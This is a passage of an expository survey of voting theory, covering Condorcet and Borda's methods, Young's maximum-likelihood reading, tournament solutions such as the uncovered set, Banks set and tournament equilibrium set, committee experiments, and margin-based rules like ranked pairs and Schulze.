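Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, credit Condorcet with the third method, now called maximin, but they find his general proposal too vague to interpret with certainty. Goto and colleagues build on successive deletion with a procedure that also discards weaker options. In this example it stops at b, because b has no defeats left once a's one-vote win over b is removed.

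### The most likely ranking

The fourth reading, from the economist Peyton Young, starts from Condorcet's view that votes are fallible judgments about which option really is better. Suppose voters judge independently and each is right about a given pair with the same probability p, above one half. A large majority is then very likely to be right. If p is 60 per cent, a majority of 101 voters picks the better of two options about 98 per cent of the time.

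Young's *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988) applies this reasoning to whole rankings. If a ranking is correct, each pairwise vote agrees with it with probability p and disagrees with probability 1 − p. The ranking that makes the actual votes most probable is therefore the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes, whatever the exact value of p.

In the sixty-voter cycle, b-c-a agrees with 104 of the 180 pairwise votes: 42 for b over c, 35 for c over a and 27 for b over a. The next best ranking, a-b-c, agrees with 100. If p is 60 per cent, the votes are (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about five, times as probable if b-c-a is correct as if a-b-c is. With three options, the most likely ranking is always the one Condorcet's remedy produces. With more options, Young's method selects the ranking that overrules the smallest total of margins. In the four-option example, this is a-b-c-d, which overrules only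 d's three-vote win over a. Putting b first would also overrule a's win over b.

John Kemeny had proposed the same rule in 1959 as a way to find a compromise between rankings. Young presents it as what Condorcet really intended, but it may be safer to say that Condorcet's theory of probability implies it. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* points out that Condorcet's own way of breaking cycles gives consistent results only for three options.

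The theory also assumes that a voter's judgments on different pairs are independent, so an individual's judgments would sometimes be cyclic. Excluding those cases does not change which ranking is most likely, because cyclic judgments are equally probable whichever ranking is correct. A more basic difficulty is that voters may want different things, and then there may be no correct ranking to find.

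### Borda's points and the 81 voters

Borda's 1784 paper criticised elections in which voters name only their favourite. In his example, which the MAA also gives, 8 of 21 voters rank option a first, more than choose either rival, but the other 13 all rank it last. Borda proposed that each ballot should score every option by its rank. With three options, the first can get two points, the second one and the last none. An option's total is then the number of votes it receives in all its pairwise contests, because each ballot gives it one point for every rival ranked below it. Since the totals are numbers, options can tie but cannot form a cycle.

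Barnett recounts in *The French Connection* that Condorcet, replying to Borda in the *Essai*, referred to him only as a "celebrated Geometer". Condorcet's counterexample has 81 voters.

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| a-b-c | 30 |
| a-c-b | 1 |
| b-a-c | 29 |
| b-c-a | 10 |
| c-a-b | 10 |
| c-b-a | 1 |

Option a is the Condorcet winner, beating b by 41 to 40 and c by 60 to 21. But b beats c by 69 to 12, so Borda's method gives b 40 + 69 = 109 points and a only 101. Any other method that gives more points for first place than for second also puts b ahead, because a and b each come last on 11 ballots and b has 39 first places to a's 31.

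The two methods pick different winners because of where voters place c. Ten voters rank the candidates b, c, a, and each gives b a two-point lead over a, while only one voter ranks them a, c, b. If c withdrew, a would win on points too, by 41 to 40.

Condorcet's own theory of judgment does not wholly favour a, either. Young noted that the option most likely to be best may not be at the top of the most likely ranking. The chance that b is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings with b first. When p is barely above one half, votes on pairs without b nearly cancel out in this sum, so b's chance depends almost entirely on the votes it receives against the other options, which are its Borda points.

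With the 81 voters, the most likely ranking is a-b-c, which agrees with 170 votes, one more than b-a-c. But if all rankings were equally likely beforehand, b is more likely than a to be best when p is below about 51.5 per cent, and a is more likely when p is above that.

### Do balanced triples cancel out?

The mathematician Donald Saari turned Condorcet's counterexample into an argument for Borda. In *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, Saari (1999) considers the three-voter cycle of a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. He argues that these votes should cancel out because each option takes every place once. They do under Borda's method, which gives every option three points, but in pairwise voting they add one vote to each of the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a.

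The 81 voters include ten such triples. Without them, 51 voters remain, and b becomes the Condorcet winner, beating a by 30 to 21 and c by 49 to 2. Removing the one triple that runs the other way (a-c-b, c-b-a and b-a-c) leaves 20 voters with the ranking a-b-c and 28 with b-a-c, so all of them rank c last and most prefer b to a. On this view, a won the original contest only because the ten triples, which should have cancelled out, added ten votes to its margin over b.

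Saari attributes the discrepancy to information that pairwise totals leave out. If two people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and a third has the opposite preferences, none of them has a consistent ranking, but their pairwise totals are the same as those of a balanced triple. Pairwise voting therefore discards the information that real voters' preferences are transitive. Saari concludes that whenever the Borda and Condorcet winners differ, the problem is with the Condorcet winner.

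Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, answers that removing a balanced triple is not neutral, because it takes away two votes for a over b but only one for b over a. Supporters of Condorcet can cancel a-b-c against c-b-a, because that removes one vote from each side of every pair. But they have no reason to cancel a triple unless they already accept Borda's assumption that what matters is an option's place in the rankings.

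Risse also thinks the imaginary voters with cyclic preferences are irrelevant, because Borda's method asks for rankings and Condorcet's defenders are therefore entitled to assume that voters have them. Saari (2006), in *Which is better*, replies that Borda totals can be calculated from pairwise votes, so the method does apply to such voters, and their cyclic preferences produce a tie. This reply supports applying Borda's method to these voters, but it does not show that a balanced triple should count as a tie in every pairwise contest.

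Supporters of Borda can defend their assumption. Risse quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who treats the number of options between a and b on a ballot as a rough measure of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. If he is right, the ten voters who put c between b and a deserve their extra influence. A supporter of Condorcet can answer that the measure depends on which other options are available. Risse concludes that both methods are reasonable and that neither side can refute the other. The choice depends on whether the group wants to rank options by their overall standing or to respect its majorities on each pair.

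### The next fifty years

Condorcet did not expect large electorates to vote on every pair of candidates. In the constitution he drafted for France in 1793, voters would name first choices and supplementary choices, and officials would add the supplementary choices to the count if the first choices produced no majority. Geneva adopted the scheme. In 1794 the Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier objected that it gave supplementary choices the same weight as first choices and could defeat a candidate whom most voters preferred to the winner.

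The Spanish mathematician José Isidoro Morales sided with Borda in 1797. He argued that an election should measure how much favourable opinion each option has, which a simple count of supporters does not do.

Pierre-Simon Laplace gave Borda's points a basis in probability, in lectures of 1795 and later writings. Suppose a voter's estimate of each option's merit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With three options, the best then has an average merit of 3/4, the second 1/2 and the last 1/4. These values are equally spaced, like Borda's points. But Laplace rejected the method for practical use, because voters would put the strongest rivals of their favourite last. In Condorcet's example, if nine of the 30 voters with the ranking a-b-c moved b to last place, b would fall from 109 points to 100, and a would win with 101. Laplace preferred to require an absolute majority.

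In 1803 the French scholar and politician Pierre Daunou argued for choosing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. If there is none, his rule repeatedly removes any option that loses to all the others, then chooses the remaining option with the most first places. In the sixty-voter cycle, Daunou's rule elects a, which has 23 first places, while Condorcet's remedy elects b.

### Dodgson, Nanson and Black

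Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, discussed cycles in an 1876 pamphlet, apparently without knowing Condorcet's work. The rule named after him chooses the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options on voters' ballots to become a Condorcet winner.

In 1882 Edward Nanson, a mathematician in Melbourne, found a way to use Borda's points without ever rejecting a Condorcet winner. His method scores each option by adding up its margins over all the others, which gives the same order as Borda's points. The scores sum to zero because one option's positive margin is another's negative margin. The method removes every option whose score is zero or less, recalculates the scores among the rest, and repeats this until no remaining option has a positive score. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every rival, so its score stays positive until it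 is the only option left.

With Condorcet's 81 voters, the scores are 40 for a, 56 for b and −96 for c. After c is removed, a beats b by one vote.

Duncan Black, who proved the theorem on single-peaked preferences, reached the subject independently in the 1940s. His method, which is simpler than Nanson's, chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the option with the most Borda points. The two methods can differ when there is a cycle. Suppose a beats b by 1, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 9. Adding up each option's margins gives Borda scores of −8 for a, 2 for b and 6 for c. Black's method chooses c, while Nanson's removes only a and then chooses b, because b beats c.

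| Profile | Condorcet's remedy | Nanson | Black | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 voters | a | a | a | b |
| Sixty-voter cycle | b | b | b | b |
| Cycle with margins 1, 3 and 9 | b | b | c | c |
| Four-option example | Unclear | a | b | b |

### Why most rules came after 1950

Few people built on the early work because few had read it. Voting was a small part of Condorcet's 495-page book, as Barnett notes, and nineteenth-century readers largely forgot it or found it obscure. Scholars rediscovered Llull's 1299 text only in 1937, and his earliest one in 1959. Black's *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958) brought Borda, Condorcet and Dodgson to the attention of modern theorists.

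Early writers also had less reason to invent many rules. They mostly wanted one workable procedure for an academy, a college or a public election, and their examples usually had three options. Brandt, Dong and Peters show that with three options, Condorcet's remedy coincides with maximin, Kemeny's rule, Dodgson's rule and several later proposals. These rules differ only with four or more options.

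Around 1950, Arrow proved that no rule for three or more options can meet four conditions at once. The rule must turn every profile into a transitive group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only voters' preferences between those two, and not let one voter dictate the result. Theorists then began to study what they could achieve by giving up one condition. Some stopped requiring a ranking and asked only for a set of chosen options. Others let preferences about further options affect the choice between two, as Borda and Nanson had done. Each approach allowed many rules, and theorists have since catalogued dozens that always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one.

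## Which options can be defended through chains of majority wins?

When every option loses to some other, an option may still beat its rivals indirectly. If a group moves from x to y, the supporters of x can propose some z that beats y, and then propose x again if x beats z. Five solution concepts build on this idea using only the majority relation. They differ in which chains of wins count as a defence. All five are simplest in a tournament, where no two options tie, and have several versions when ties are allowed.

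### The top cycle

An option belongs to the top cycle exactly when a chain of majority wins, of any length, leads from it to every other option. The top cycle is also the smallest nonempty set of options whose members all beat every option outside it, so in a tournament it is the first block. Theorists have reinvented it several times under different names. Brandt and Lederer, in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, list versions by Good in 1971, Smith in 1973, Sen in 1977 and Schwartz in 1986.

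The top cycle is easy to compute. Each member beats every option outside the cycle and so has more wins than any of them, which means the option with the most wins must be a member. We start with that option, add every option that beats one already in the set, and repeat until there are none left to add. The five-option example is a single block, so its top cycle contains all five options.

The top cycle can include an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative. Suppose Ines ranks four options x-w-y-z, Jon ranks them y-z-x-w and Kay ranks them z-x-w-y. All three prefer x to w, yet both are in the top cycle with y and z, because x beats w, w beats y, y beats z and z beats x. If the group votes on z against x, then brings in y and finally w, sincere voters reject x in the first vote, then choose y over z and w over y, although they all prefer x to w.

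Looking ahead does not always prevent this. Many parliaments use a successive procedure, in which options come up one at a time and the first to win a majority is adopted. Suppose the order is w, y, z, x. If the group rejects w, farsighted voters will accept y, because rejecting y would lead to z and a majority prefers y to z. Ines and Kay prefer w to y, so they accept w. Brandt and colleagues report in *Tournament Solutions* that the options farsighted voters can reach under this procedure, depending on the order, are exactly those in the top cycle.

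Brandt and Lederer consider the drawback tolerable. Unanimous preferences are unlikely in large electorates, and most real elections have a Condorcet winner, in which case the top cycle contains only that winner. A group could also discard unanimously rejected options first, but this requires knowing more than which option beats which. The top cycle's size is a greater problem when there are many options. In McKelvey's spatial model, the top cycle usually includes almost every possible policy.

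### Assigning objects to people

A similar problem arises when a group has to share out objects, such as rooms in a house, with one for each person. Each option is then a complete assignment, and each person cares only about their own object. Five people and five rooms give 120 assignments. Brandt, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Majoritarian Assignment Rules*, proved that with five or more people the top cycle can have only five sizes: one, two, all but two, all but one, or all of the assignments. (Two assignments often tie, and a chain here may include ties as well as wins.)

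The top cycle has one member when everyone has a different favourite object. That member is the assignment in which each person gets their favourite, and any other assignment makes somebody worse off and nobody better off. The top cycle has two members when two people have the same first and second choices, nobody else's favourite is either of those objects, and the others all have different favourites. The two members differ only in which of the two people gets which of their top two objects.

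In every other case, the top cycle includes all or almost all assignments. If everyone has a different last choice, it leaves out only the assignment that gives everyone their last choice. It leaves out two assignments if two people agree on their last two choices and the others all have different last choices, none of which is either of those two objects. Otherwise it leaves out none. With five people, the top cycle can therefore contain 1, 2, 118, 119 or all 120 assignments. A computer checked every profile for five people, and the proof for larger groups works by reassigning objects among five people at a time.

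In one example with seven people, an assignment of objects gives several of them their last choice, yet a chain of majority decisions leads from it to every other assignment. Each step makes a few people slightly worse off and frees objects that others want much more.

### The uncovered set

The uncovered set allows only short chains of majority wins. Peter Fishburn in 1977 and Nicholas Miller in 1980 proposed it independently, building on an idea that Donald Gillies had used in game theory in 1959. In a tournament, x covers y if x beats y and everything that y beats. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers.

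At least one option is always uncovered, because covering cannot form a cycle. If x covers y and y covers z, then x beats z and everything z beats, so x covers z too. A cycle would therefore make an option cover itself, which is impossible because no option beats itself.

An option x is uncovered exactly when it can reach every other option through a chain of at most two majority wins. That is, for every other option y, x either beats y or beats some z that beats y.

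Suppose x cannot reach y in one or two steps. Then y beats x, since there are no ties. Nothing that x beats can beat y, so y also beats everything that x beats. Therefore y covers x. Conversely, if y covers x, then y beats x and everything that x beats, so x cannot reach y in one or two steps.

In the five-option example, this test removes only e.

| Option | Reaches directly | Reaches in two steps |
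|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, e | d, through b or c |
| b | c, d | a, through d; e, through c or d |
| c | d, e | a, through d; b, through e |
| d | a, e | b, through a or e; c, through a |
| e | b | c and d, through b; cannot reach a |

Option e needs three steps to reach a, through b and d, because a beats both e and b, the only option that e beats. Option a therefore covers e, and the uncovered set is a, b, c and d. A computer can find this set quickly, even in a large tournament, by counting the routes of one or two steps between each pair of options.

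Covering also removes w from the four-option case above, because x beats w and also beats y, the only option that w beats. More generally, if every voter prefers x to w, then x covers w, because any majority that prefers w to another option also prefers x to that option.

Brandt and colleagues cite a stronger result, that the uncovered set is the largest choice with this guarantee for a rule that uses only the majority relation. If an option is covered, everyone prefers some other option to it in at least one profile with the same majority relation. In the five-option example, suppose Ines ranks the options d-a-c-e-b, Jon b-c-d-a-e and Kay a-e-b-c-d. All ten majorities are as before, but all three voters now prefer a to e. A rule that uses only the majority relation therefore has to exclude e to keep the guarantee.

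Strategic arguments also support the uncovered set. If x covers y, a candidate does at least as well with platform x as with y against any rival platform, and better against some. Legislators who expect further proposals have a similar reason not to put effort into y. If opponents replace an uncovered option, its supporters can restore it in at most two votes.

The uncovered set is also much smaller than the top cycle in the spatial model. Majority votes can lead from the yolk's centre to any uncovered policy in at most two steps, and each step moves outward by at most twice the yolk's radius, so every uncovered policy is within four radii of the centre. For the three-member council with ideal points at the corners of a triangle, four radii is about 23 thousand euros. The policy (72, 72), which a series of majority votes reached, is about 37 thousand euros from the centre, so it is covered.

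The difference is just as clear for assignments. Brandt and colleagues checked all of the roughly nine million essentially different profiles for five people and five objects, and found that most had only two uncovered assignments.

### Farsighted voting and the Banks set

The Banks set contains the possible outcomes when voters look ahead under the amendment procedure, the usual series of two-way votes in committees and legislatures. Jeffrey Banks described these outcomes in 1985.

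In the five-option example with the order b, c, d, a, e, sincere voters keep b against c and d, then switch to a, which also beats e. Farsighted voters reason back from the last vote. Because b would lose to e there, a vote between b and a is really a choice between e and a, and a wins. Option c would also lose to a at that point, but d would beat a and then e. Keeping b or c against d would therefore lead to a, so farsighted voters choose d, which goes on to win.

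A shortcut to the same answer is to go through the agenda backwards, listing each option that beats everything already on the list. Here e starts the list, a joins because it beats e, and d joins because it beats both. Option c is left out because it loses to a, and b is left out because it loses to both a and e. The last option to join, d, is the outcome.

The options on the finished list can be ordered so that each beats all those below it. No other option beats everything on the list, because it would have been added. The Banks set consists of the top option from every such list, and these are exactly the outcomes that farsighted voters can reach in some order of voting.

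In the five-option example, a heads the ladder a-b-c, b heads b-c-d, c heads c-d-e and d heads d-a-e. No option outside any of these ladders beats all three of its members. Option e can head only the ladder e-b, and a beats both e and b. The Banks set is therefore a, b, c and d, the same as the uncovered set.

The Banks set always lies inside the uncovered set. If x covers y, then x beats every option on any ladder that y heads, including y itself, so x can be added on top. But an uncovered option can still be outside the Banks set if every ladder it heads can be extended at the top, as in this seven-option tournament from *Tournament Solutions*.

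| Option | Beats |
|---|---|
| a | b, d, f, g |
| b | c, d, e, g |
| c | a, d, e, f |
| d | e, f, g |
| e | a, f |
| f | b, g |
| g | c, e |

Option d is uncovered because it reaches a through e, b through f, and c through g. But e, f and g form a cycle, so no ladder can include all three of them. If d heads a ladder containing e and f, c beats every option in it. Similarly, a beats d, f and g, and b beats d, g and e. Farsighted voters will therefore never choose d, whatever the order of the agenda. The Banks set is a, b and c.

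It is easy to find one member of the Banks set, because the backward list works for any order, but finding all of them is much harder because a large tournament can have very many ladders. Gerhard Woeginger proved in 2003 that deciding whether a given option belongs to the set is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every tournament would therefore also give fast solutions to many other problems that have no known fast method.

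### The minimal covering set

Sometimes an option is uncovered only because the list includes another option that the rule rejects. In the five-option example, c can reach b only through e, which is covered. If e drops out, b beats c and d, while c beats only d, so b covers c and the rule now rejects c too.

One remedy is to reapply the rule to the options it has chosen until it removes no more, which here would leave a, b and d. But repeating a rule this way often creates another fault, which is that an option can drop out of the chosen set because it has gained a win.

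In 1988 Bhaskar Dutta proposed looking for a set of options whose members are enough to justify excluding each option outside it. A set B is a covering set if, whenever any one outside option is added to B, some member of B covers that option within the enlarged set. Dutta proved that every tournament has exactly one covering set that contains no smaller covering set, called the minimal covering set, and that it lies inside the uncovered set.

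In the five-option example, this set is a, b and d, which form a cycle. If c joins them, b covers it, and if e joins them, a covers it. No smaller set works. With only a and b, for instance, d could join and complete the cycle, so neither would cover it. The set a, b, c fails because d, if added, would be uncovered among the four.

In 2008 Felix Brandt and Felix Fischer found a fast way to compute the minimal covering set without checking every possible group of options. Their method starts from the bipartisan set, a solution concept based on lotteries, which always lies inside the minimal covering set. It then looks for outside options that would be uncovered if they joined, adds some that must belong, and repeats until no such options remain.

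In *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, Brandt (2008) showed that Dutta's idea works with other rules in place of the uncovered set. Starting with a rule that rejects only an option that loses to all the others produces the top cycle, while starting with the Banks set produces a new concept, the minimal extending set.

The minimal covering set and the Banks set always have at least one option in common, but neither always contains the other. The minimal covering set excludes options that cannot be defended against those in the set, while the Banks set excludes options that farsighted voters would never choose under the amendment procedure.

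### The tournament equilibrium set

Thomas Schwartz's tournament equilibrium set (1990) assumes that some defeats matter more than others. Schwartz imagined voters who can form majorities and make agreements, then abandon those agreements for better ones. Suppose both y and z beat x, and z also beats y. A majority that wants to replace x with y may not hold together, because a majority would abandon y for z.

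We therefore apply the rule to the options that beat x, as if they were the only options. *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* (Dickey and Terzoglou, 2026) calls the options chosen this way the serious challengers of x. The definition refers to itself but is not circular, because the options that beat x are always fewer than the whole list.

A set of options is retentive if it contains all the serious challengers of each of its members. The tournament equilibrium set combines all the minimal retentive sets, those that contain no smaller one. For the five-option example, the steps are:

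| Option | Loses to | Serious challengers |
|---|---|---|
| a | d | d |
| b | a, e | a |
| c | a, b | a |
| d | b, c | b |
| e | a, c, d | a, c, d |

Option e is not a serious challenger of b, because a beats both of them. The three options that beat e form a cycle, so all three are serious challengers of e. A retentive set that contains a must also contain d, and one that contains d must also contain b. The only serious challenger of b is a, so a, b and d form a retentive set. Any retentive set that contains c or e must also contain a, and therefore b and d, so the tournament equilibrium set is a, b and d.

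The same construction connects the tournament equilibrium set to the top cycle. If the starting rule chooses every option, then every option that beats x counts as a serious challenger, and the minimal retentive set is the top cycle. The next round uses the top cycle to pick the serious challengers, and each later round uses the rule produced by the round before. Brandt, Brill and colleagues proved in *Minimal Retentive Sets in Tournaments* that this process always ends at the tournament equilibrium set, whatever the starting rule. In the five-option example, it takes two rounds.

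### Schwartz's conjecture

Schwartz conjectured in 1990 that every tournament has only one minimal retentive set. Two attractive properties of the rule turned out to hold if and only if the conjecture is true. The first is that an option never loses its place by gaining a win, and the second is that removing unchosen options never changes the choice.

For two decades the evidence favoured the conjecture. A computer check of every tournament with up to 12 options found no counterexample, and neither did a search of billions of random tournaments with up to 50 options.

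But Brandt, Chudnovsky and colleagues proved in *A counterexample to a conjecture of Schwartz* (2011, published in a journal in 2013) that a counterexample exists with about 10¹³⁶ options. It is too large to write down, and the proof does not specify it exactly.

The first step is to construct a tournament with two groups of options, A and B. For every ladder in A, some option in B beats all of its members, and for every ladder in B, some option in A does the same. Group A has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 options. If coin tosses decide the contests within A, there is a nonzero chance that no ladder has more than 30 options, so at least one set of results has this property. For each ladder in A, B has one option that beats every member of the ladder and loses to the rest of A.

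B can then have up to 2⁴⁵⁰ options, or about 3 × 10¹³⁵. But the same coin-toss argument shows that the results within B can be chosen so that no ladder in B has more than 900 options. Each option in B beats at most 30 options in A, so the options in such a ladder together beat at most 900 × 30 = 27,000 options in A. Since A has 32,768 options, at least one of them beats every option in the ladder.

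The counterexample joins two copies of this tournament, with groups A1 and B1 in the first copy and A2 and B2 in the second. A1 beats B2 and loses to A2, while B1 beats A2 and loses to B2. For any option v, if a ladder of options that beat v has an option from the other copy at the top, some option from v's own copy beats v and the entire ladder, so it can be added above them. The Banks set of the options that beat v therefore comes entirely from v's own copy. Serious challengers always belong to that Banks set, so each copy is retentive and contains a minimal retentive set.

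*A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets* (Brandt and Seedig, 2013) then gave an explicit counterexample with only 24 options. It has two groups of 12 with the same internal pattern of wins. Each group divides into two halves, and each half beats one half of the other group and loses to the other half. Every option loses to some options in the other group, but its three serious challengers all come from its own group, so each group is retentive.

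According to Dickey and Terzoglou, who credit the result to Yang's *A Further Step Towards an Understanding of the Tournament Equilibrium Set* (2016), the conjecture holds for every tournament with up to 14 options. The smallest counterexample therefore has between 15 and 24 options. Random searches suggest that counterexamples are extremely rare, so the failure may seldom matter in practice, but the rule is not guaranteed to behave well in general.

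The tournament equilibrium set is also very hard to compute. Dickey and Terzoglou proved in November 2026 that deciding whether a given option belongs to it is PSPACE-complete, which is as hard as deciding whether the first player can force a win in a certain logic game with many alternating moves. The difficulty comes from the many smaller choices that the definition requires. Rival retentive sets are not the cause, because the tournaments in the proof, and all smaller tournaments within them, have only one minimal retentive set. Finding a single member of the set is much easier in these tournaments. A fast method exists whenever some option loses to at most four others, and each of these tournaments has an option that loses to at most three.

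| Solution concept | Five-option example | Seven-option tournament | Testing whether an option belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d, e | all seven | Fast |
| Uncovered set | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | Fast |
| Banks set | a, b, c, d | a, b, c | NP-complete |
| Minimal covering set | a, b, d | a, b, c | Fast |
| Tournament equilibrium set | a, b, d | a, b, c | PSPACE-complete |

### Do committees choose uncovered options?

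Most experiments on these concepts concern the uncovered set, because it gives a definite prediction in the spatial model, where the top cycle usually excludes almost nothing. For a long time, researchers could not calculate the uncovered set for most arrangements of voters. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that checks which points in the policy space are covered by others, first on a coarse grid and then on a finer one.

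They first applied it to a 1978 experiment by Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott, who had compared committee decisions with the predictions of 16 theories and rejected 12 of them. In a series with no undominated policy, the outcomes clustered together, and none of the theories explained this well. Of the 15 committees in that series, 12 had chosen a policy inside the uncovered set, and another had chosen one very close to it.

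Members of the research team then ran 103 sessions of their own, first reported in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008). Each participant had an ideal point and earned more money the closer the final policy was to it. Voting began from a policy that everyone wanted to change. Randomly chosen participants made proposals, and the group voted on each one and then on whether to stop. The five-member committees could exchange messages by computer, while the 35-member groups used paper and communicated little or not at all.

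| Group and arrangement of ideal points | Sessions | Inside the uncovered set | Inside or within one grid unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, first | 28 | 28 (100%) | 28 (100%) |
| Five members, second | 28 | 17 (61%) | 21 (75%) |
| 35 members, first | 25 | 10 (40%) | 16 (64%) |
| 35 members, second | 22 | 10 (45%) | 13 (59%) |

The outcomes were concentrated in part of the space, whereas a simple reading of McKelvey's theorem might suggest that they would be scattered across it. In the second five-member arrangement, the uncovered set made up only 18 per cent of the policies that no other policy beat unanimously, but it contained 61 per cent of the outcomes. When the researchers moved some ideal points, the outcomes moved with the uncovered set. But fewer than half of the 35-member groups ended inside the set, so it did not strictly limit what they could choose.

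These experiments could not show that covering caused the pattern. Uncovered policies tend to be central, and central policies often divide the payoffs fairly evenly, so committees might choose them because they seem fair.

Jan Sauermann's *Prosociality in Majority Decisions* (2021) separated the two explanations by keeping the uncovered set the same and changing which policies gave members equal payoffs. Committees chose a policy in the uncovered set 94 per cent of the time when the set contained the equal-payoff policies, but only 4 per cent of the time when it did not. In this experiment, fairness predicted what committees chose far better than covering did. The theory of the uncovered set assumes that people vote only according to their own payoffs, so it may still apply to groups that do. But its success in the earlier experiments is weaker evidence for it than it first seemed.

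## Which options win by scores, corrected rankings or sizes of majorities?

Rules based on chains of majority wins often select several options. Even the strictest of them selects three in the five-option example. Other rules narrow the choice by giving each option a score, or by overruling the fewest majorities needed for the rest to form a ranking. Many also use the size of each majority.

In 1977 Peter Fishburn divided voting rules into three classes according to the information they need. C1 rules, which include the top cycle, the uncovered set and the other rules based on unweighted chains of wins, need only the majority relation. C2 rules, such as Nanson's and Black's methods, also need the margins. C3 rules need the full profile, because their outcomes can differ between two profiles with identical margins.

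Relying on margins alone implies a view about how to treat voters. Holliday cites a proof by Ding and colleagues that a rule needs only the margins exactly when it meets three conditions. First, swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot has the same effect whoever the voter is and wherever the two options stand. Second, two voters with opposite rankings cancel each other out. Third, the same idea applies to options that voters leave unranked.

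### Counting wins and correcting results

The simplest C1 rule chooses the option with the most wins. It is named after Arthur Copeland, who proposed it in 1951, although Llull's first system for electing a prelate already worked this way. In the five-option example, a has three wins and no other option has more than two, so Copeland's rule chooses a. A Copeland winner is always uncovered, because an option that covers another has at least one more win.

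Another way to understand the rule is to count losses. Option a loses only to d, so reversing that one result would make a the Condorcet winner. Every other option would need at least two reversals.

Patrick Slater's rule of 1961 instead reverses as few results as possible to turn the whole majority relation into a ranking, and chooses the option at the top. In the five-option example, reversing d's win over a and e's win over b gives the ranking a-b-c-d-e. One reversal is not enough, because the cycles a-b-d and b-c-e have no result in common. No other two reversals would break all the cycles, so a is the only Slater winner. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan proved that each result Slater's rule reverses belongs to a three-option cycle that none of the other reversals would break.

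Copeland's rule gives the same credit for beating a strong option as for beating a weak one. The Kendall–Wei method corrects for this by repeatedly recalculating each option's score as the sum of the scores of the options it beats. The Markov set, which Jean-François Laslier defined in the 1990s, has a similar purpose. Brandt and colleagues explain it by comparing the options to table tennis players. The winner of each match holds the table and plays a randomly drawn challenger. The rule chooses the option that would hold the table for the largest share of the time in the long run.

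In the long run, each option must leave the table as often as it reaches it. Its share multiplied by its number of losses therefore equals the combined share of the options it beats. Option a loses only to d, so its share equals the combined share of b, c and e. Solving the five equations gives these results.

| Option | Wins | Long-run share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 19/49, or 39% |
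| b | 2 | 9/49, or 18% |
| c | 2 | 7/49, or 14% |
| d | 2 | 11/49, or 22% |
| e | 1 | 3/49, or 6% |

The Markov set therefore contains only option a. Options b, c and d have two wins each, but d has the largest share of the three because it beats a. Google's PageRank method for ranking websites uses a closely related calculation.

### Bringing in the margins

In the four-option example, a and b each have two wins, so Copeland's rule chooses both. Slater's rule chooses a, because reversing d's win over a is enough to produce the ranking a-b-c-d. The Markov set also contains only a, which is at the table 40 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for b.

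These rules would choose the same options if d beat a by 99 votes instead of 3. Five well-known rules that use margins disagree at the actual margin of 3, but would all choose b if it were 99.

Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that overrules the smallest total margin, and here it chooses a. Every ranking must overrule a total margin of at least 3 because a, c and d form a cycle, and the ranking a-b-c-d overrules exactly 3.

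Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The table compares it with Split Cycle, a newer rule that treats each cycle separately and discards its smallest majority.

| Majority | Margin | Ranked pairs | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over c | 11 | Accept | Keep |
| c over d | 9 | Accept | Keep |
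| b over d | 7 | Accept | Keep |
| b over c | 5 | Accept | Keep |
| d over a | 3 | Skip, because of the cycle a-c-d | Discard, as the smallest in a-c-d |
| a over b | 1 | Accept | Discard, as the smallest in a-b-d and a-b-c-d |

Ranked pairs ends with the ranking a-b-c-d and chooses a. Split Cycle leaves both a and b without a defeat, so it chooses both.

Minimax chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. The worst defeats are 3 for a, 1 for b, 11 for c and 9 for d, so minimax chooses b. Simpson proposed the rule in 1969 and Kramer independently in 1977, so it is also called the Simpson–Kramer method.

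Markus Schulze proposed the Schulze rule in 1997, and the Debian software project uses it. The rule compares chains of majority wins, where a chain's strength is its smallest margin. The strongest chain from b to a has strength 3, because b beats d by 7 and d beats a by 3. The only chain from a to b is the direct win, with strength 1. The rule therefore places b above a, although a majority prefers a to b. Option b wins overall because it also has chains of strength 5 to c and 7 to d, while neither has a chain back to b stronger than 1.

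Goto and colleagues proved in June 2026 that a process of elimination always finds the same winners. It first divides the options into blocks, as for a tournament, and discards every option outside the first block. It then deletes the smallest remaining majority, divides the options into blocks again, and discards any block that loses to another. It repeats these steps until no majorities remain.

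In the four-option example, the method first deletes a's win over b. The cycle a-c-d remains, but b beats c and d and no longer loses to a, so the method discards all three options in the cycle and b wins.

### Can an overruled majority still count?

The rules differ in how they treat a's one-vote win over b. That win has the smallest margin in two cycles, a-b-d and a-b-c-d, which is a reason to set it aside. But both cycles depend on d's win over a, which is itself the weakest win in the cycle a-c-d.

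Ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule discard d's win over a. Nothing else contradicts a's win over b, so a comes first. Split Cycle and the Schulze rule compare each majority with the original chains and cycles, so d's win over a still helps to set aside a's win over b, even though it is too weak to stop a from ranking above d. Minimax also counts d's win over a, as a's worst defeat, although it doesn't check for cycles.

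Supporters of a can say that b's defence relies on the claim that d should defeat a, which the group has rejected. Supporters of b can reply that it is odd to reject a three-vote majority and then let a one-vote majority decide the election.

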